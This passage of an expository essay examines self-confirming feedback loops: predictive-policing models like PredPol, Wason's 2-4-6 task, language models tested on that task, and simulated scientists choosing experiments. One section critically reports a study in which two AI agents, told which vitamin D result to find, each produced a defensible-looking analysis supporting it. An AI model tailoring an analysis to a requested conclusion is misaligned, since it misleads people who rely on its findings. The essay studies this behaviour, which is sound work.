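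The researcher in the model either accepts a study and treats its result as exact, or ignores it. She cannot draw a weaker conclusion from it. In slides for a talk on the paper, Ellis and Spiegler (2024) say they would also like to model a choice between a strong assumption that lets her answer an ambitious question and a weak one that lets her answer a modest question.

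## Police patrols sent where earlier patrols found crime

A police department that forecasts crime from its own records assumes that places with more records have more crime. But officers write many of those records, and they can only record what happens where they are. If a forecast sends them back to the places with the most records, they record more crime there, which raises the next forecast for the same places.

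Predictive policing is the use of such forecasts to decide where police go or whom they watch. The best-studied system is PredPol, which almost sixty US cities had adopted by 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and estimates the rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

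where the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes in that box. The first term, $\mu_n$, is the box's usual rate. Each recorded crime then adds $\theta\omega$ to the estimate, and this addition fades at a rate $\omega$, much as aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake. Officers get a map of the highest-scoring boxes for each shift. Nothing in the formula allows for how often police were in a box when they recorded its crimes.

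### Drug crime in Oakland

Measuring how far police records misrepresent crime requires an estimate of crime from another source. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) made such an estimate for illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They built a simulated population that matched the city's residents, then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people used drugs in each small area.

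The estimated drug users were spread across the city roughly in proportion to its population. But police had made most of their drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, where there were about 200 times as many as in other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and noted where it would have sent patrols. The algorithm picked the areas that already had the most records. Black residents would have been in targeted areas about twice as often as white residents, and people of other races 1.5 times as often, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

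Up to this point the forecasts had no effect on the records, so the algorithm was only copying an old pattern. To add such an effect, Lum and Isaac ran it again, increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever it sent patrols and using the larger figures in later forecasts. The algorithm then forecast an increasing share of crime in the areas it was already targeting. The police records are real, but no Oakland officer followed these forecasts, and the 20% is an assumption.

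PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime and that it uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked. She said that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could use a health survey as a check. On the first objection, Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime.

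Lum gives the second objection too little weight. The loop depends on who starts a record, not on whether it ends in an arrest. A burglary usually enters the records because the victim calls the police. Drug possession has no victim to call, so most records of it exist because an officer was there. Oakland's drug data are therefore close to the worst case for this kind of forecast.

### Two districts and an urn

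*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. It represents the crime records as an urn with one red ball for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each in B.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district that matches its colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
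3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If not, the urn stays as it was.

Ensign and colleagues assume that the department wants to patrol each district in proportion to its crime, so the share of red balls is both the department's forecast of district A's share of crime and A's share of future patrols.

Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second crime comes from A with probability 2/3. If the second also comes from A, the probability for the third is 3/4. The chance that the first four crimes all come from the same district is 40%, compared with 12.5% if the officer chose districts by tossing a coin.

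The share of red balls eventually settles, and it can settle at any value between 0 and 100%. If the urn starts with $r$ red and $b$ black balls, the final share follows a Beta$(r,b)$ distribution. With one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black, the final share will be between 57% and 63% about 95 times in 100. So when the true rates are equal, the loop does not widen an old difference on average, but it never corrects it either. A department that sends 60% of its patrols to A will find 60% of its crimes there, which seems to confirm the split, and the same is true of any other share.

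If the rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the officer ends up always going to the second district, although it has only 52% of the crime. The proof concerns the limit, however, and says nothing about how long this takes. The table shows the time it would take if the urn started with ten balls of each colour and luck averaged out:

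| True crime rates | B's true share of crime | Days until B gets 60% of patrols | Days until B gets 90% of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 11% | 52% | 13,400 | 3 trillion |
| A 10%, B 20% | 67% | 110 | 4,800 |
| A 10%, B 30% | 75% | 50 | 1,070 |

With rates of 10% and 11%, B would take about nine billion years to get 90% of the patrols. In any real department, luck and the records it started with would matter far more than a difference that small.

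The loop runs faster if the department discards old records, as PredPol does by training on a limited period. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They used the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, which started with 609 and 379 balls, and took the true rates from Lum and Isaac's estimates. The first area has 57% of the drug use in the two areas and starts with 62% of the balls. Its share of patrols approaches 100%. In an average run, it would reach about 94% after 1,000 days, compared with about 70% if the department kept every record.

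Forgetting also makes the outcome worse when districts have equal crime rates. Eventually, chance removes the last ball of one colour, and the officer never visits that colour's district again.

### Reports from residents, and a correction

Residents can report crimes in a district whether or not an officer is there, so their reports weaken the loop. Let $w$ be the weight of crimes that officers discover and $1-w$ the weight of those that residents report, and suppose that both kinds occur at the true rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. If A's share of patrols is $x$, the share of new records that come from A is

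$$\frac{w\lambda_A x+(1-w)\lambda_A}{w\lambda_A x+w\lambda_B(1-x)+(1-w)(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

In the long run, $x$ settles where this equals $x$. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that this value is still wrong unless the department ignores what its officers discover or the two rates are equal. But the error is often small. With equal weights, the busier Oakland area gets 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. With equal weights and crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district gets 54% instead of 52%, and even if reports have only a tenth of the weight it gets 62%, not 100%. The error is larger when the rates are further apart. With rates of 10% and 30% and equal weights, the second district gets 82% instead of 75%.

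These figures are based on the assumption that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes, which they do not. Isaac cites research that found non-white victims in the United States were less likely to report crimes, and a study that estimated that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. The number of reports can therefore depend on how the police behave as well as on how much crime there is.

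The department can remove the loop by correcting for how likely it was to patrol each district. Suppose that both districts have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 90% of patrols. In 1,000 days the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues propose that the officer draw a second ball after finding a crime, and record the crime only if the two balls have different colours. The officer then records about a tenth of the 90 crimes in A and nine tenths of the 10 in B, which is nine from each, so the records show equal crime rates.

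This throws away 82 of the 100 crimes. The department could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its chance of being patrolled, which gives $90/0.9=100$ for A and $10/0.1=100$ for B. Statisticians have weighted uneven samples this way since Horvitz and Thompson described the method in 1952. Crimes that residents report need no such correction.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, which they ran 300 times, for a simulated year each time. The uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the true ratio but were still noisy.

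The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol, so a department that patrols only its top twenty boxes would have to send some patrols elsewhere at random. In the PredPol test, Ensign and colleagues chose at random where the officer went each day. The method also corrects only for where officers go, not for what they do there. If A and B had the same amount of crime but officers in A recorded twice as many of the offences they saw, the corrected records would show twice as much crime in A.

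### What happened on real patrols

Every loop described so far ran on a computer, but parts of the loop also appear in actual policing. Isaac cites a study of New York, where arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their strategy. The increase shows how strongly enforcement can affect police records, but no forecasting system was involved.

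The only randomised evidence on arrests comes from Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

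They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, either in the divisions as a whole or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did recorded crime, because the algorithm picked places with more of it:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
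|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is decent evidence that, at least in the short run, the algorithm did not make arrests much more biased than analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both the algorithm and the analysts.

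The experiment is also a poor test of the loop. Its forecasts used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars that people had reported, so the extra arrests did not affect later forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues say any feedback would then lead police towards places where residents ask for help. They would be less optimistic about forecasts based on arrests or on offences that officers can choose to ignore. The two kinds of map also alternated from day to day within the same divisions, so a bias that built up in the records over months could have affected both.

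Isaac objected that most of the arrests were unrelated to the crimes in the forecast. In Foothill, over 41% were for minor offences such as loitering and drug possession. He also converted the arrests inside the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents and found a significant increase only for Black people.

That second result is unreliable. The test he used needs counts, but he applied it to rates, which exaggerates the evidence from small groups. In Foothill, where 3.4% of residents are Black, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 2 to 9, and converting those 11 arrests to a rate per 100,000 makes them look like many more. Across the three divisions, the raw counts of arrests in the boxes did rise more for Black people, as he suspected, from 82 to 182, compared with 87 to 144 for Latino and white people. But chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

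Jabri studied how patrols affect crime records in a US jurisdiction of over a million people, which she does not name. In November 2019 the police there added two kinds of burglary to their PredPol forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept computing boxes the old way but showed them to no one. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers were told to patrol with similar boxes they would have been told to patrol before the change.

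Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots more than doubled, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though the evidence is weaker. The increase in traffic arrests fell disproportionately on Black people.

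So a forecast that directs patrols can either undermine or confirm itself. It undermines itself if the patrols prevent burglaries, because fewer are then recorded in the area, like the two medical theories that each did badly when the researcher acted on them. It confirms itself if the patrols mostly uncover offences that nobody would have reported. In Jabri's jurisdiction the forecasts used gunshot calls but not traffic incidents. She had no data on where officers went, so her results show the effect of telling them to patrol a box.

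Other evidence suggests that officers often ignored the boxes. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US police departments. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had more Black, Latino and poor residents than the rest of their jurisdictions. But in the 11 departments that released arrest records, arrest rates in those places were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. The forecasts were biased, but The Markup could not show that they changed what police did.

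The company had known about the unequal targeting. A 2018 study led by one of its founders estimated that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The Markup reports that the study also found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said that doing so would have meant less protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That reply is reasonable if the records show where the victims are, but the critics doubt that they do.

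### Audits and bans

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that officers usually spent little time in PredPol's boxes. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were out of service or from officers driving through, and officers rarely started any activity there. The Inspector General warned against drawing strong conclusions about the effect on crime. If PredPol hardly changed patrols, it could not have distorted the crime records much, so the audit counts against a strong feedback loop in Los Angeles as well as against large benefits.

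Isaac reports that some officers in nearby Burbank also complained that PredPol sent them to obvious places such as shopping centres, or even to a police station after a surge in reports made there.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing two months later. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

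US police use of AI is growing faster than the rules for it, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). Some newer systems pick out vehicles instead of places. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that searches licence-plate camera data for suspicious driving patterns and flags cars for officers to stop. An agency that used the results of such stops to improve its forecasts would face the problem of the two districts again, because it would learn nothing about the cars it let pass unless it also stopped some of them at random.

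## People and language models searching for a hidden rule

In most of the cases so far, the learner had to give something up to test the option she neglected, such as a patient's recovery or a patrol somewhere else. Psychologists have long used a puzzle in which people can run tests without giving anything up, and many still choose only tests that cannot show them to be wrong.

### The 2-4-6 task

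For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to find it.

1. The student writes down three numbers and her reason for choosing them.
2. The experimenter tells her whether they fit the rule.
3. She tries more triples until she feels highly confident, then announces a rule.
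4. If it is wrong, the experimenter tells her so and she carries on, for up to 45 minutes in all.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first thought of something more specific, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with that idea might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 1-3-5. All of them fit, and she grows surer each time. But every triple that goes up by two also fits the true rule, so no number of such triples could tell the two rules apart. Once she is sure of her rule, she sees no reason to prefer any other triple, so her belief and her choices form a self-confirming equilibrium.

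Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six who were right had tried an average of eight triples, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who were wrong.

Wason also measured how the students had tested their ideas. For each student, he compared every reason she gave with the triple she gave it for and with all her later triples, then divided the number of mismatches by the number of matches. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 who were wrong had tried no triples that conflicted with any of their reasons.

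By the end, 21 students had found the rule, but 15 of them did so only after hearing that an earlier answer was wrong. Wason pointed out that in real life no authority gives such verdicts. Without that feedback, those 15 would presumably have kept believing a false rule.

Even after students heard that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted it in just over half of cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule.

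### When confirming tests are the right ones

Psychologists came to call this behaviour confirmation bias, and many treated it as a general flaw in human reasoning. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the label confuses testing cases expected to fit the rule with avoiding refutation. A positive test examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will fit the rule, and a negative test examines one that it predicts will not. Either can refute the hypothesis if the prediction fails, but whether it can fail depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule.

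Suppose a student's hypothesis is "numbers that go up by two". The table shows what she could learn from each kind of test under five different true rules:

| True rule | Her hypothesis is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | 6-8-10 fits, as every positive test would | 2-4-7 fits, which refutes her |
| Three even numbers | partly right | 1-3-5 does not fit, which refutes her | 4-6-2 fits, which refutes her |
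| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1-3-5 does not fit, which refutes her | 2-4-7 does not fit, and no negative test would |
| Decreasing numbers | entirely wrong | 6-8-10 does not fit, which refutes her | 9-5-1 fits, which refutes her |
| Numbers that go up by two | right | 6-8-10 fits | 2-4-7 does not fit |

The fourth row could not occur in the original game, because 2-4-6 fits both her hypothesis and the true rule. Positive tests are certain to mislead her only in the first row, which Wason built his task around. In the third row, a student who followed the usual advice and tried only triples that broke her own rule would never find out that it was wrong.

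A researcher seldom knows which row describes her situation, but she may know roughly how common the thing she is studying is. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis about who has it also picks out 100 people, only 50 of whom are ill. The hypothesis wrongly includes 50 healthy people and misses 50 ill ones. The doctor has a 1 in 2 chance of refuting it if she examines someone it picks out, but only a 1 in 198 chance if she examines one of the other 9,900 people.

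In general, let $h$ be the share of all cases that the hypothesis picks out, and assume that this is also the true share. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the chances that a positive and a negative test will refute the hypothesis, then

$$\frac{z^+}{z^-}=\frac{1-h}{h}$$

So positive tests are more likely than negative ones to refute a hypothesis that covers about the right number of cases, whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property. Klayman and Ha argue that this is usually true in research, since people mostly study unusual things, such as rare diseases or stars with planets. They show that much the same holds when noisy results keep any single test from being conclusive.

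The 2-4-6 task violates the assumption about size. About 162,000 of the million ordered triples of numbers from 1 to 100 are in increasing order, but only 96 go up by two, so the student's hypothesis is far too small. No positive test can refute it, while a triple picked at random has a 16% chance of doing so. Four random triples would give her about an even chance of discovering her mistake, and ten would give her an 83% chance.

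She could also discover it without trying to refute anything. One of the students who were right first time gave a reason for each triple that the triple matched. She tried 8-10-12 as an example of even numbers going up in twos, then 2-6-10 as an example of even numbers going up in fours. Both fitted, so the second triple showed that the numbers need not go up in twos, although she had chosen it to illustrate a different idea. (On Wason's measure it counts as a mismatch with her earlier reason, so a high ratio does not show that a student was trying to prove herself wrong.)

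Klayman and Ha cite a 1980 experiment in which Ryan Tweney and colleagues called triples that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and asked participants to find both rules. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they were much more successful. Having a second hypothesis helped them more than being critical of the first, because they tested their idea of a MED triple by trying examples of it, and those were exactly the triples they would otherwise have neglected.

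Outside the laboratory, negative tests often have greater drawbacks than positive ones. Klayman and Ha discuss a university panel that admits the applicants it expects to succeed. The panel can easily see whether the students it admits do well, but to learn whether it is turning away good applicants, it would have to admit some it expects to fail. The researcher who had to use an unpromising treatment on a patient to learn how well it worked faced the same problem.

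### Language models play the game

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can play the same game. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them: Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They count eleven models because they ran each Qwen3 model with and without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have replaced them.

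In each episode, a model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it guesses the rule and proposes a triple to test. It is told whether the triple fits, but never whether the guess is right. The 80 test episodes use 16 rules, and each starting triple fits four of them. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "positive and negative numbers mixed" and "at least one multiple of three". A model succeeds if it names the right rule at any point, even if it later guesses a different one. This is more lenient than Wason's procedure, in which students were told to announce a rule only when they felt sure.

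With the ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jhaveri and colleagues call a test disconfirming if the triple breaks the rule the model has just guessed, so it is a negative test in Klayman and Ha's sense. Every model made more confirming tests than disconfirming ones, with ratios of disconfirming to confirming tests from 0.14 to 0.72. These ratios are not comparable with the students' 1.79 and 0.24, because Wason also compared each triple with all the earlier reasons.

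Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But switching on the reasoning mode raised success while lowering the ratio. The table gives the success rate of each Qwen3 model, with the ratio in brackets. The last column adds a prompt borrowed from human studies:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with the "opposites" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) |
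| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) |

Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way. The models may have made better use of positive tests. Jhaveri and colleagues mention Klayman and Ha's argument but set it aside because most of their rules are broad. But some are very narrow. "All three are cube numbers" fits only about one triple in 11,000 within the permitted range, while "at least one is odd" fits seven in eight. If the cube rule is true and a model guesses the odd rule, a positive test will almost certainly show that the guess is wrong. A negative test would seldom help, because only one all-even triple in 8,000 consists of cubes.

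Another possibility is that reasoning helped the models think of the right rule. A smaller experiment supports this, in which Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of twelve candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses, the models named the right rule in 69% to 79% of episodes. Some of that was luck, since five different random guesses would include the right rule 42% of the time. But the smallest model had managed only 21% in the full game, with ten times as many tests.

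Once the models had the list, choosing different tests made little difference to how often the two larger ones succeeded. The "opposites" prompt more than doubled their ratios but raised their success rates by about two percentage points at most. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the game had become too easy for better tests to matter. The result would also make sense if the models' main problem in the full game was not having thought of the true rule.

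### Prompts and training that change the tests

The prompt in the table, "think in opposites", is an instruction to pick a feature of an earlier triple, build a triple with the opposite feature, and see whether it still fits the rule. The other prompt that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed is the DAX and MED version of the task, in which the model has to state both rules.

They report that these prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but that figure covers only the six models that used reasoning. Without reasoning, average success was 19% before either prompt, 25% with the opposites prompt and 13% with DAX and MED. Across all eleven models, the two prompts together raised success from 32% to 39%.

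The effect also depended on the type of rule. With the DAX and MED prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but fell from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even ones. There were only 15 episodes of each type, so some of this may be chance.

A prompt helps only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that a model had chosen under the opposites prompt, without showing them the prompt. When each model was trained on its own tests, Qwen3-32B rose from 41% to 64% and Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35%, though the gain for Qwen3-8B narrowly missed statistical significance.

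The small model improved much more when it learned from the large one, reaching 59%. But it also reached 44% by imitating tests that the large model had chosen under the ordinary instructions, which didn't tell it to look for opposites. So more than half of the small model's improvement came from copying a better model.

To test whether the habit carried over to another task, they used a game that developmental psychologists invented for children. Some objects switch on a machine when the player places them on it, and the player has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. After training on number triples alone, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these puzzles, up from 57%. An untrained Qwen3-32B solved 86% when given an opposites prompt written for this game. None of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved significantly.

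Training on triples also helped Qwen3-8B correct its mistakes in mathematics. When it could retry after each wrong answer, it eventually solved 60% of one set of competition problems instead of 33%. This task differs from the original problem because the model was told each time that its answer was wrong, which is feedback a learner in a self-confirming loop never gets.

### Newer models and a game with words

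*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) reports results for twelve mostly newer models. It uses words instead of numbers, partly because language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. A player might see three obscure vertebrates, such as the pocketed bat and the skimmer, when the rule is "animals". As in Wason's version, the player's first hypothesis is then usually too narrow. Players had up to 20 turns in each of 100 games, and they learned at once if a guess was wrong.

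The best player, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of its games. GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Small models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

The stronger reasoning models mostly ran tests aimed at refuting their own hypotheses. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. In the April study, by contrast, Qwen3 ran fewer disconfirming tests when it used reasoning. Newer models may have learned to test differently, or the word game may make it more obvious that a hypothesis could be too narrow. The two studies used different models and different games, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

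Bertolazzi and colleagues also counted how often a test refuted the player's current hypothesis, using another language model to judge how each hypothesis related to the true rule. The rate ranged from 18% of tests for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. About half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted its current hypothesis, a lower rate than GPT-OSS-120B's, but it won more games.

A player that refutes its hypothesis still has to think of a better one. In the games they lost, models more often held hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the true rule. Some guessed rules about spelling, such as that all the words began with the same letter. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost. These guesses could have caused the losses or resulted from them, because a losing player uses all 20 turns and has more time to run out of sensible ideas.

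One weakness of the design is that each model also played the experimenter in its own games, and some gave wrong answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues checked a sample of the answers by hand and found that most models were right between 85% and 95% of the time. The errors did not predict which games a player lost, but the sample included only one test and one guess per game.

### Agents that analyse scientific data

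Researchers now use language models as agents that carry out whole analyses, choosing the data, the statistical methods and the comparisons. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that these agents lack the check that makes them useful in programming, where they can run the code they write and a wrong program usually fails a test within seconds. An agent analysing a fixed dataset cannot run the experiment that would refute its explanation, so more analysis may only give it more explanations that fit.

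To illustrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey from 2017 and 2018. They told agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B to find no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, and both delivered:

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
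|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 points | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 points | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, but the numbers hardly conflict. Agent B's interval is wide enough to include agent A's estimate, so agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. A reader who saw only the two summaries, "a significant link" and "no evidence of a link", would still be misled. Because the agents were told which answer to find, the demonstration also does not show whether they would favour confirming analyses on their own.

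Fa and Culjak propose that a claim based on an agent's analysis should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own results, but each attempt took time that they could have spent on the next paper. An agent can make the attempt with almost none of their time, so they have less excuse for skipping it. Fa and Culjak also propose that journals ask for a runnable version of each analysis, which reviewers could have their own agents try to refute.

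POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, already does part of this. It designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combines the results in a way that limits how often it accepts a false one. According to Fa and Culjak, it checked hypotheses roughly as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, who analyse biological data by computer, in a fraction of the time. So far, it has worked only with existing databases.

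Klayman and Ha's argument applies to these agents too. A positive test can be a serious attempt at refutation. For example, Agent A could look for its vitamin D link in a survey from another year, where its hypothesis predicts the link will also appear. Failing to find it in a survey large enough to show it would count against the hypothesis.

Fa and Culjak do not measure how often agents look for such tests unprompted. The word game gives a rough idea of how widely models differ: the share of tests that refuted the model's current hypothesis ranged from 18% to 59%. But a test in that game is free and the answer is immediate and usually correct, whereas a laboratory experiment may take months and give an unclear result. An agent that mostly chooses refuting tests in the game might not propose them when they are expensive.

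An agent also can't make up for missing observations by being more critical of the ones it has. To correct the researcher who gave up on a good treatment, it would have had to tell her to try the treatment on more patients. Fa and Culjak accept this, and want agents to design new experiments as well as reanalyse old data. They expect agents will eventually run these experiments themselves in automated laboratories.

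## Simulated scientists who let theories choose their experiments

A student in Wason's number game would probably have discovered her mistake within a few tries if she had picked triples at random. In *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2026) asked whether scientists would learn more if they chose experiments at random too. Most advice tells scientists to let theories guide the choice. Karl Popper told them to run the experiments most likely to refute their theories, and Imre Lakatos stressed crucial experiments, for which two theories predict different results.

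In Zollman's earlier network models, researchers chose between only two treatments. Here the simulated scientists, or agents, explore an artificial world and have to build their own theories of it. The world contains objects with several measurable properties, such as members of an alien species who differ in height, weight and memory. The objects fall into clusters, and within a cluster some properties are correlated.

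1. An agent fixes the value of one property, and the world returns an object that has it.
2. She adds the object to her data and refits her theory. The theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that squeezes each observation into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. Those few numbers can't hold everything, so she has to find regularities.
3. Agents in her group share observations or theories.
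4. She picks her next experiment by one of seven strategies.

Agents who use any strategy except random choice start with ten random observations and still choose at random a tenth of the time.

Dubova and colleagues measured perceived success by how well the agents' theories rebuilt the data that their own group had collected. They measured actual success on a representative sample of the whole world, which the agents never saw. The main experiment consisted of 9,060 simulations with 300 observations per group, in worlds of varying complexity and groups of varying size. In the table, the last two columns compare each strategy's average error with that of random choice, so a negative number means a better fit:

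| Strategy | Where the agent experiments next | Error on own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Near a result her theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | Near a result her theory explains well and a colleague's theory predicts differently | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | Near a result on which her theory and a colleague's differ | −405 | +667 |
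| Falsification | Near a result her theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Near a result her theory explains badly and a colleague's theory predicts differently | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | Far from her earlier results | +158 | +262 |
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |

Agents who chose experiments to confirm their theories did worst, although their strategy looked best to them. An agent who can describe tall, heavy aliens keeps studying tall, heavy aliens, and her theory fits them better and better. Agents who tried to refute their theories also did worse than those who chose at random, because they kept choosing cases similar to earlier failures and ended up with too many odd ones. Agents who sought novelty collected data that were varied but not typical of the world. They came second to agents who chose at random, and tied with them in some analyses.

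What these agents do is only loosely "falsification". Popper wanted scientists to derive a risky prediction from a theory and test it, possibly somewhere nobody had looked before, but the agents only look again near a result they already have. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence against revisiting one's failures than against Popper's method.

### Why success still looks like a good sign

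Groups with higher perceived success tended to have higher actual success, even though the strategies that looked best did worst. Dubova and colleagues measured this relationship with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of simulations in which the two measures agree on the ranking minus the share in which they disagree. Tau was 0.35, so the measures agreed in about two-thirds of pairs.

An invented example with four groups shows how both results can hold:

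| Group | Error on own data | Error on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Simple world, random choice | 10 | 12 |
| Simple world, confirmation | 5 | 20 |
| Complex world, random choice | 30 | 36 |
| Complex world, confirmation | 20 | 60 |

In both worlds, the confirming group seems to do better but actually does worse. Both errors are larger in the complex world, though, whichever strategy a group uses. The two errors put four of the six possible pairs in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.33. Success is a fair guide to truth when a scientist compares her results with those of colleagues who use the same method, and it misleads her only when she uses it to choose a method.

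Dubova and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that their result is not a simple case of overfitting, in which a theory fits its data so closely that it predicts new cases worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation pools groups that faced different worlds, so it could arise just because some worlds are easier than others.

They also looked for conditions in which theories would be a better guide. They limited the number of observations, because a scientist who can run only a few experiments might gain more by choosing them carefully. They gave agents well-developed theories at the start, because a good theory might lead to better experiments than a poor one. Neither change enabled theory-guided agents to end up with better theories than agents who chose experiments at random.

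The agents who started with good theories are the more surprising case, because they began near the truth and moved away from it. This probably happened because they kept refitting their theories to whatever data they collected. A neural network that trains mostly on one part of the world tends to get worse at the rest.

### The most informative test

Statisticians have a more careful way to let a theory choose experiments, called Bayesian adaptive design. Researchers have used it in drug discovery, clinical trials and psychology. Suppose a researcher wants to learn some unknown quantity $\theta$. For every experiment $x$ she could run next, she works out how far she expects the result $y$ to move her belief:

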